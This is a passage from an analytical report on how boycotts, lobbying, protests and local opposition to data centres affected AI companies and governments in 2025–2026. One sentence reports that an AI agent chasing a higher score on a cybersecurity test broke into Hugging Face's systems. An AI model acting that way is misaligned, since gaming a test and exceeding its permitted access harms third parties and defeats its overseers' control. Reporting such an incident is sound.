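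The campaign that changed an AI company most in this period hardly used crowds. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024, it announced a plan that would end that control. More than fifty California nonprofits and foundations objected. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and prominent academics, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter against the plan.

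The opponents appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and could have sued to block the conversion. On 5 May 2025, a little over four months after announcing the plan, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chairman said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was also suing to stop the conversion, which gave OpenAI another reason to change its plan.

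The opponents got only part of what they wanted. Under the final arrangement of October 2025, the nonprofit appoints the new company's board but owns only about a quarter of the company, which dropped its earlier limits on investors' profits. The attorneys general did obtain promises about the independence of OpenAI's safety committee. Still, OpenAI reversed a central part of a plan that it considered important for raising money, whereas the hunger strikers won nothing. The letter-writers probably did better mainly because they had found two officials who could block the plan. Their public campaign gave those officials arguments and political cover, but it might have achieved very little without the officials' power.

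### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using ChatGPT, had no such officials to appeal to. It began in January 2026 over political donations by OpenAI's leaders and the company's government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. It attracted thousands of pledges at first.

Its trigger came on Friday 27 February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Trump administration said it would label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and within hours OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Earlier that week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's position. Altman said the contract contained the protections Anthropic had wanted, but many critics didn't believe him.

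QuitGPT could respond immediately to OpenAI's Pentagon deal because it already had a website, a slogan and a list of other chatbots to try. It soon claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action. This figure included people who had cancelled a subscription, signed up on the website or only shared a boycott message, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that the claim had risen to 2.5 million within about a week of the deal. *Raving Against the Machine*, from the Substack newsletter psstpsst, later put the number of people cancelling subscriptions at more than four million. Nobody outside the campaign has checked any of these totals, and the last one assumes that every participant cancelled a paid subscription.

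### What a 295% rise means

The most repeated number came from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before, or almost four times as often. This percentage isn't enough to work out how many users left without also knowing how many people delete the app on an ordinary day.

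Sensor Tower published only the percentage rise in deletions, so the share of users who deleted the app depends on the normal rate. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes it each day, a 295% rise would mean that about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. If the normal figure is one in 10,000, about four in 10,000 did.

A short spike also adds few uninstalls overall. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their usual daily level, so the extra deletions over those four days equalled about eight ordinary days' worth. Some people who deleted the app will have kept using the website or reinstalled the app later, and some people will have cancelled a paid plan without deleting anything.

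IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) shows how easily such figures mislead. Sensor Tower had said that uninstalls normally changed by an average of 9% from one day to the next. The article called this average daily "churn", which would mean that 9% of users left every day. At that rate, ChatGPT would lose 94% of its users in a month without any boycott.

Figures for people still using ChatGPT are more informative. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, though people may generally use it less at weekends. Compared with the previous week, it was down 2%. Website visits fell further, to 17% below the previous week on Sunday. But on Monday the app's worldwide daily users rose 3% from the day before. Lee's data suggest a modest loss in the United States and no visible loss elsewhere.

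### What happened to OpenAI's business

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if 2.5 million had left, it would have lost less than 0.3% of them. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, considered a much larger loss of 10 million users. If 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would have lost about $10 million a month. Twelve months of those losses would equal 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn that year.

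This estimate could be too low, because boycotters may be more likely than other users to have a subscription to cancel. The 2.5 million people certainly weren't all paying $20 a month, but even if they had been, the loss would have been $600 million a year, or 2% of the target, which OpenAI could have absorbed.

Later figures are consistent with this. At the end of July, OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By December it claimed 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). It had claimed 50 million subscribers in February, but that count excluded business customers, so the number did not necessarily double.

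OpenAI's revenue did eventually stall. It grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, then stayed at an annual rate of about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, but it is a poor explanation for a slowdown that began seven months after the Pentagon deal and followed a summer of rapid growth. A report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributed at least part of the slowdown to customers' dislike of the company's newest model.

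OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott, and no study has tried to estimate by how much. Alberto notes that ChatGPT's share of the American market for chatbot apps had already fallen before the Pentagon deal, from 69% in January 2025 to 45% in January 2026. Someone who saw only the figures from March onwards could easily mistake continuing gains by Google and other competitors for an effect of the boycott.

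### Why the contract changed

OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to change their contract within days, long before OpenAI could have known what the boycott would cost. Altman and other executives spent the weekend defending the deal. By Monday 2 March, Altman had approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research, to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two sides agreed on new language that day but had not yet signed it.

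The original contract restricted the use of Americans' "private information". The new text also covered data the government buys, such as phone location records and browsing histories. It said OpenAI's systems "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Altman added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the company's services without a further change to the contract.

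This closed a gap, because American agencies can buy information from data brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. But a ban on "intentional" surveillance leaves room to argue about intent, and outsiders could not see the whole contract. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, said that the new text significantly improved the surveillance terms but did not address autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, quotes him and reports that other legal experts doubted whether anyone could enforce the restrictions.

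Altman wrote in a message to staff that the company should not have rushed to announce the deal on a Friday and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He later told employees that the public reaction had been "really painful". Axios also links the change to the backlash. Pressure clearly played a part, but the Pentagon had little reason to resist the change, since its officials said they had never planned to spy on Americans.

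It is much harder to say whose pressure worked. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one of the company's researchers posted that he didn't think the deal was worth it. Users were deleting the app, lawyers were criticizing the published wording, and Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions from strangers online. QuitGPT's protest outside OpenAI's headquarters can't have been a cause, because it took place on 3 March, the day after the new terms. The online boycott and the staff opposition are both plausible causes. As Intel did over its serial number in 1999, OpenAI reacted to embarrassment before it could have measured its losses.

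Pressure thus changed the wording of the contract but not OpenAI's decision to work with the military. QuitGPT had objected to the deal over "killer robots and mass surveillance", and the company made a concession on only one of them. For a campaigner with a short timeline, getting a result within three days is excellent. But the boycotters won a limit on how one customer may use OpenAI's models, which does not slow the development of stronger ones.

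### Where the customers went

Many people who left ChatGPT switched to Claude. Anthropic's app reached first place in Apple's American App Store that weekend, and on 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. It had already climbed from 42nd place before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements to the top ten afterwards, and stayed there, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. A new feature for importing chat history may also have helped. ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude.

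Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million by holding to its limits on military work, but it gained thousands of new customers, who offset some of the loss. People who want AI companies to refuse such work may be encouraged, because other companies could learn that refusing has commercial benefits as well as costs.

The QuitGPT boycott is a much more doubtful success for those who want AI development to slow down. Boycotters moved their money from one leading developer to another that was building equally powerful models. A boycott of this sort leaves the industry as a whole with about as much money as before. QuitGPT also recommended Google's Gemini, and Google accepted similar military terms two months later.

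In September the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus called for a boycott of generative AI in general, which would avoid this problem but be much harder for people to join. Switching chatbots takes a few minutes, but people who give up chatbots altogether may have to change how they work, and many would have to join the boycott before the companies noticed.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic slowed down slightly when it delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.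 A commenter on that post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

The AI Futures Project's median estimate, that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later, doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can still run smaller experiments and its rivals can continue all their work, so a delay that hurts Anthropic may barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system.

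The Stop the AI Race marchers had instead wanted every leading developer to stop together, and had asked each company only to promise that it would join in. Anthropic stopped without waiting for the others, but only for a few weeks and at one stage of its work. In the same essay, Amodei rejected the marchers' wider aim, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

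There is no direct evidence that the marchers influenced the delay. Amodei said the company had acted on its own initiative and that no security incident had prompted the delay. He had reasons to present it that way, since an executive gains nothing by admitting that protesters can change his schedule, and his company had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. But his denial is not evidence that the marchers had an effect.

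Pressure from inside the companies, such as their employees' call for a slowdown that summer, has a better record. At the start of September, Anthropic made some temporary changes to its pace. According to Fortune (2026), when Anthropic announced them, it said that senior leaders and many of its staff had signed a letter asking for more coordination, and it promised to say how it would contribute. Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared later that month, and the training delay followed in November. Anthropic itself connected the letter to its plans, which it has never done with a march, though this sequence doesn't prove that the letter caused the delay.

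OpenAI had also paused model training that summer, after an AI agent trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced the pause and that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

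Protesters may still have helped indirectly, by making it more normal for employees to call for a slowdown. Nobody has tested this, and the employees had better information than the protesters and more to offer their bosses. If the effect exists, it should be strongest at companies whose staff already have doubts, which would make Anthropic a better target than a company whose staff have none.

After Anthropic's September announcement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His point also applies to the November delay. If all the leading developers had stopped for the same six weeks, none would have fallen behind the others, and dangerous capabilities would probably have come later by much more than three days. In his essay, Amodei asks for a law that would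 block companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless their safety had kept up. Only governments can pass such a law, but it is closer to the marchers' demand than anything Anthropic has done alone.

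## What public pressure and expert lobbying have each won from governments

Experts began winning AI rules from governments in 2023, when protests about AI drew only a handful of people. Public pressure had its first big success in July 2025, when the US Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI. Since then, public pressure has achieved the most against data centres.

| Result | Who mainly won it | Time taken | Position in December 2026 |
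|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Experts | 11 months after ChatGPT | Cancelled within 15 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Experts | 11 months after ChatGPT | Still testing models |
| EU AI Act | Experts | 3 years from first proposal | In force, some duties postponed |
| California's frontier AI law | Experts | 20 months, including a failed bill | In force |
| New York's frontier AI law | Experts | 9 months | Takes effect in January 2027 |
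| Defeat of a ban on state AI laws | The public and state officials | 7 weeks | Congress has passed no general ban |
| Refusals of data centres | Residents | Usually months | Holds locally |

### Rules that experts won

Biden's executive order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the federal government and share the results of its safety tests. Biden relied on a Korean War-era law that gives presidents power over industry, so he didn't need Congress and avoided a long fight. But this also let Trump cancel the order alone, which he did on his first day back in office.

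Seven companies had given the White House voluntary safety promises in July 2023, so Biden would probably have issued an executive order on AI even without outside experts. Without them, though, his staff would have been much less likely to think of a threshold based on computing power. The government's AI testing institute remained after Trump revoked the order, although his officials removed "safety" from its name.

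The British institute has lasted better. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI". That June the government put him in charge of a new taskforce, which became the institute in November. It hired researchers from the leading AI companies, and other countries set up similar bodies, according to Transformer. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister in 2023, wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, so he might have created something similar without Hogarth, but ordinary civil servants could not have tested the models. The institute cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. This may have helped it survive, since companies have little to gain from its abolition.

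The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. Transformer credits safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies with the Act's requirements for transparency and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. France, Germany and Italy tried in late 2023 to replace the binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation, but failed, and they might have succeeded without the advocates.

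The 2026 postponement gave companies another 12 to 16 months to meet the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Industry had pressed for more time, and the technical standards were not ready. Civil society groups objected, but without a large public campaign behind them. The postponement did not cover the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, so it was a smaller loss for people worried mainly about catastrophe than for those worried about unfair hiring.

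After vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics what the state should do instead. Their report helped to shape a milder bill, SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 1047 would also have required them to be able to shut a model down.

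New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that reduced the fines and made it more like California's law. Neither state saw large demonstrations for its law. Without the specialists who worked on the drafts, both states would probably have focused on deepfakes and children's use of chatbots, which worry more voters, and not addressed catastrophic risk.

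### The Senate vote of July 2025

A clause that House Republicans added to a large budget bill in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by one vote. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version, then abandoned it within about a day as critics attacked it. Early on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

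That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the clause, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Leicht credits the defeat to conservative anger that Blackburn and the broadcaster Steve Bannon channelled, and says PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" in comparison. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also opposed the idea. These officials had their own powers to protect and would have objected even if no one had called them. If only they had objected, the five-year version might still have passed, because Republicans could lose three of their own senators and still pass it.

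The vote came about seven weeks after the clause appeared, which is very fast for Congress. It also protected the experts' work, because under the House version California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. Conservatives who phoned their senators about state laws helped make SB 53 possible, though they had probably never heard of it.

Republican leaders considered adding a similar clause to the annual defence bill that autumn, but gave up. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the order as a challenge to the will of voters in states as different as California and South Dakota. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order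 was weaker than the clause the Senate had rejected. But public pressure had not removed the threat to state laws, and by late 2026 members of Congress were still arguing over how far a federal AI law should override them.

### Residents against data centres

Data Center Watch and Relae publish the main counts of data centres that local opposition has held up. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, is a climate company that began publishing its own tracker (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

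| Period | Compiler | Projects | Value | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2025 | Data Center Watch | – | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
| April to June 2025 | Data Center Watch | 20 | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
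| July to September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, and the figures for the record first quarter of 2026 come from its *Q1 2026* (2026). The 45 projects held up in the second quarter were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

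The last row can't be compared directly with the others because Relae left out projects that were only delayed. Relae counted seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025, so by its measure cancellations more than doubled in a year. In Data Center Watch's first report, projects that opponents had blocked made up less than 30% of the affected investment. None of these totals shows how many developers later built the same project elsewhere. Developers also often apply in several places for a project they intend to build once, so the dollar figures probably overstate the loss.

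Residents can stop a project because the developer usually needs permission. A local council may have to rezone the land, and other authorities may have to approve the water supply and back-up generators. Opponents may need to persuade only three members of a five-person council, all of whom live nearby and want to be re-elected. By contrast, marchers outside OpenAI, including the two dozen who joined the October 2026 walkout there, were asking for something the company was free to refuse.

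*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects in Relae's latest count and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The developers may also have been responding to the veto, since a company that expects to lose a vote saves money by leaving early. Andy Cvengros, who works on data centre deals for the property firm JLL, told Fortune (2026) that he had seen seven or eight recent deals in which opponents went door to door, gave out shirts or put signs in gardens. Some of these projects would have failed anyway for lack of power or finance, but it is hard to believe that councils would have turned down so much tax revenue if nobody had complained.

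Opponents have also moved from fighting single projects to seeking general rules. Data Center Watch counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states for its first report and 843 in 49 states by mid-2026. In early 2026 legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Data Center Watch says Maine came within one House vote of a ban. New York Governor Kathy Hochul later began the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that companies like Amazon and Google use. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida acting before any developer has made a proposal. For someone who wants to slow AI, a general rule is more useful than blocking a single project, because a developer can't escape it by moving to the next town.

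### Do blocked projects slow AI?

So far the industry has kept growing. *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an article on the property company's market figures, reports record construction in the first half of 2026. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, long the world's largest market, as the busiest place to build. This looks more like relocation than decline. But only 1.4% of space in the main markets was vacant, so a company that loses a site can't easily rent equivalent space while it looks for another site.

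In February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the data centre capacity due in 2026 might arrive late. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* lists local opposition as one cause, alongside power shortages and permit problems. Nobody has worked out how much of the delay each causes. If a site would have waited two years for a grid connection anyway, a six-month fight over zoning may not delay it any further.

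Suppose the AI industry plans to double its computing power in a year, growing at a steady rate, and opponents delay a fifth of the new capacity. The industry would end the year with 1.8 times its starting capacity, about eight weeks behind schedule. If opponents delayed 45%, it would be about 19 weeks behind.

The second figure is plausible. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the November elections that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned American data-centre expansion. Hashim also expects new limits on building in Georgia and Texas, where Democrats won the governorships, which would leave developers with fewer places to move to.

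The leading AI developers would probably be affected less by this than other companies, because they can outbid others for scarce space and can train a model almost anywhere with enough power. When capacity runs short, smaller firms and ordinary cloud customers are likely to go without first. Developers could also build more abroad, though TechSpot reports that similar campaigns have appeared in Europe, Australia and South Africa. Some progress also comes from better methods, which need less new construction. A national moratorium might therefore delay dangerous systems by weeks or a few months, and the scattered local refusals of 2025 and 2026 have probably delayed them by less.

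Most residents complained about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and lost green space, and weren't trying to slow AI. A company can meet many of these objections by paying for its own power plant and using quieter equipment, without limiting which models it trains.

### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio and that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large operators that want tax breaks (Merchant, 2026, *A generative election*). *'We're not for sale'* (AFP, 2026) describes the votes as one of the clearest signs that anger about the AI boom crosses party lines. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents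 are already organised, so the result doesn't mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

AI's effect on the congressional elections is much harder to judge. Most of the AI money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. The industry's main network was Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and supports candidates from both parties.

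According to Gage, the industry's groups spent $27.9 million for and against candidates, and groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. These figures leave out lobbying and general advertising. Still, McCoy's prediction that safety advocates could never match the industry's money was wrong for this election, largely because one AI company funded the advocates.

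The spending achieved little. In June, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counted $250 million in combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI groups and found that most of what they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

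Groups that attacked the industry's allies appeared to do best, but Gage warns that the effect of their money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent money against ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Nine of them were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Public First's results also mostly followed party lines. The four Democrats Gage lists among its candidates won, and four of the five Republicans lost. If a candidate's position on AI had moved many votes, the Republicans Public First backed should have done better.

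In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters could name several such factors, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that more of them cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They consider AI's influence on the congressional results unclear. Hashim concludes that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures, but Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats to win.

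Chow could be right if voters were thinking about their electricity bills. Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 election for governor of Virginia partly by promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for power, according to GZERO Media. Democrats in more than 130 federal and state races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in 2026. Candidates clearly thought the issue would help them, and that belief affects how they behave in office whether or not it was correct. The Democrats would almost certainly have won the House without the issue.

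### What the next Congress might pass

Experts had a bill ready before the midterms, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced. It covers the most powerful AI models and would override some state laws. In December, Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Elmore had recommended this arrangement in 2023, in which the public gives politicians a motive to act and specialists write the legislation.

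Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and less interference with state laws. The day after the election, he thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, which would leave them needing four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. He also thinks AI companies will soften their opposition to avoid angering the new majority. If he is right, the election will have led within months to a law that two years of lobbying in Washington could not secure, though lobbyists will have decided much of its content.

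Trump could still veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even on Hashim's highest estimates of the Democrats' gains, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat might persuade Trump to sign a bill on testing. A national moratorium on data centres, which some leading House Democrats want, looks harder to achieve. In September Trump said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*).

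Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has worse prospects than either. Besides the ban and pause, it would outlaw any system with certain "precursor" traits and create a federal department for AI, according to Reason. It would require far more of the companies than a testing law does. It also lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

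Casar has named a narrower aim as a priority for the new Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI. The ban would cover the work that most alarms people who expect advanced AI soon, and no town council can stop that work by refusing a permit. But it would be difficult to write, because Claude already takes part in most of Anthropic's research. Legislators would have to decide how much help from a model is too much, and inspectors would need a way to check what happens inside the company. Voters who are angry about their electricity bills can give Congress a reason to act on AI, but they can't settle how much help the law should allow.

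## Whether a mass movement would keep its aim and its credibility

The voters who rejected data centres in November were mostly worried about their bills and neighbourhoods, while many founders of AI protest groups are worried about human extinction. Sceptics such as Leicht predict that a movement containing both groups will stop focusing on extinction, and that extremists, hidden donors or party politics will discredit the movement. There is now some evidence for or against each prediction.

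### Which harms move people to act

Social Change Lab ran the most direct test of campaign messages in March 2026, a larger version of the experiment it had sought money for on Manifund. The researchers gave 3,467 British adults randomly assigned texts, covering 11 harms of AI in all, and then measured how willing people were to act. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

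On the lab's index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The index compares the harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which goes beyond stating an intention but takes very little effort.

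*The data center fight is going global* (Rogers, 2026) reports that anger was more strongly associated with willingness to act than fear or anxiety were. The researchers randomly assigned the texts participants read but couldn't assign their emotions, so people who were already inclined to act may have become angrier.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that messages about extinction do so badly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to see a place for themselves in a story in which everyone dies. Its own test, with 1,063 people, favoured messages about jobs, relationships and mental health, but in the lab's trial, jobs and relationships scored well below the environment. The results may differ because a harm can worry people without making them act. Job losses are the harm that people mention most often without prompting.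 According to Transformer, the lab also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

The ranking could also change with the news. During a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok, more of the trial's participants wrote angrily about children's safety. The trial took place six months before staff at Anthropic and OpenAI issued a new wave of public warnings that AI might kill everyone. Extinction might score higher today, but probably not high enough to draw large crowds to protests. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, wrote in late November that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue was not yet extremely important to them.

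This creates a dilemma for campaigners who care mainly about extinction, because the messages that attract the most people attract them for other reasons. If recruitment followed the lab's index exactly, a message about the environment would bring in about seven people for every one who joined because of extinction. The environmental message would be the better choice if more than one in seven of those people came to support limits on dangerous models, but nobody has measured that share. A group with ten years could recruit widely and measure it, while a group with two years would have to guess and would have little time to persuade its new members.

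Campaigners could also say more about what protest can achieve. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, tested five arguments for defending protest rights on 3,493 British adults. Only the texts showing that protest works increased the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, by 2 percentage points. In Britain, 73% of people think protest rarely or never makes a difference, so Sherman is probably right that campaigners need to persuade people they can change something.

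However, the study was about protest rights, and its result may not carry over to AI. The most convincing local victories over AI are blocked data centres, so campaigners who followed this advice might still end up talking about the environment.

### What the coalitions asked for

At the London march in February 2026, Fournes told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. A musician told Transformer that he would license only legitimate uses of AI. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

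The October walkout had a similar mixture. Irreplaceable quoted AI researchers' warnings about extinction, then declared that people would not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for the industry's profits. A broader group of organisations signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. They included PauseAI, ControlAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

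| Demand | Main supporters | Likely effect on the most dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| A freeze on development | The walkout's organisers, PauseAI | Large, if it covers work inside companies |
| Fewer data centres | Residents, climate groups | A modest delay |
| Protection for jobs and creative work | Unions, artists | Little |
| Limits on chatbots for children and in schools | Parents, teachers | Little, unless the law also requires safety tests |
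| Limits on military use and surveillance | QuitGPT, some technology workers | Prevents some uses without slowing development |
| Citizens' assemblies with legal power | Pull the Plug | Depends on what the members decide |

So far, the safety groups have not dropped their demands to please their allies. The walkout's call for a freeze went further than the demand of one of its partners, Stop the AI Race, which asks companies to pause only if their rivals do. Leicht's prediction seems to fit the campaigns' results better than their demands. Residents have stopped dozens of data centres, but no council has limited what a company may train.

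Climate campaigners had an easier task than AI campaigners do. Transformer credits them with linking immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to the long-term danger. Petrol cars cause both, so reducing traffic helps with both. AI's immediate and long-term harms are less closely connected, since a developer can satisfy a data centre's neighbours and still train the same model.

Compulsory independent testing, combined with a duty to report serious incidents, is probably the policy that best serves both sides. A parent wants to know whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, and a safety researcher wants to know whether it deceives its operators or could help someone make a weapon. One regulator could require tests for all of these.

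In Britain, a narrow concern led to a broader law, the Online Safety Act. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm online, and her father became a prominent campaigner. The Act gave a regulator powers over many kinds of harmful content, and the government later moved to cover AI chatbots more fully. But Parliament took almost six years after her death to pass it, and the first main duties applied only in 2025. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, a testing law would need to pass and take effect much faster.

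A testing law could also fail to cover the danger that safety groups fear most, which comes from models that companies use only internally. Families need protection from products that companies release, so they have little reason to insist on testing internal models. Safety groups would have to win that requirement themselves, and legislators might well give it up in negotiations.

Some potential allies think safety campaigners are taking over the conversation. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that warnings of future catastrophe have dominated public debate and drawn attention away from what AI is already doing to people and their rights. They also say that treating risk as a technical problem favours technical fixes over accountability and remedies for people who have been harmed.

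The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The result doesn't settle the argument among organisations, which compete for donors' money and legislators' time.

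### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

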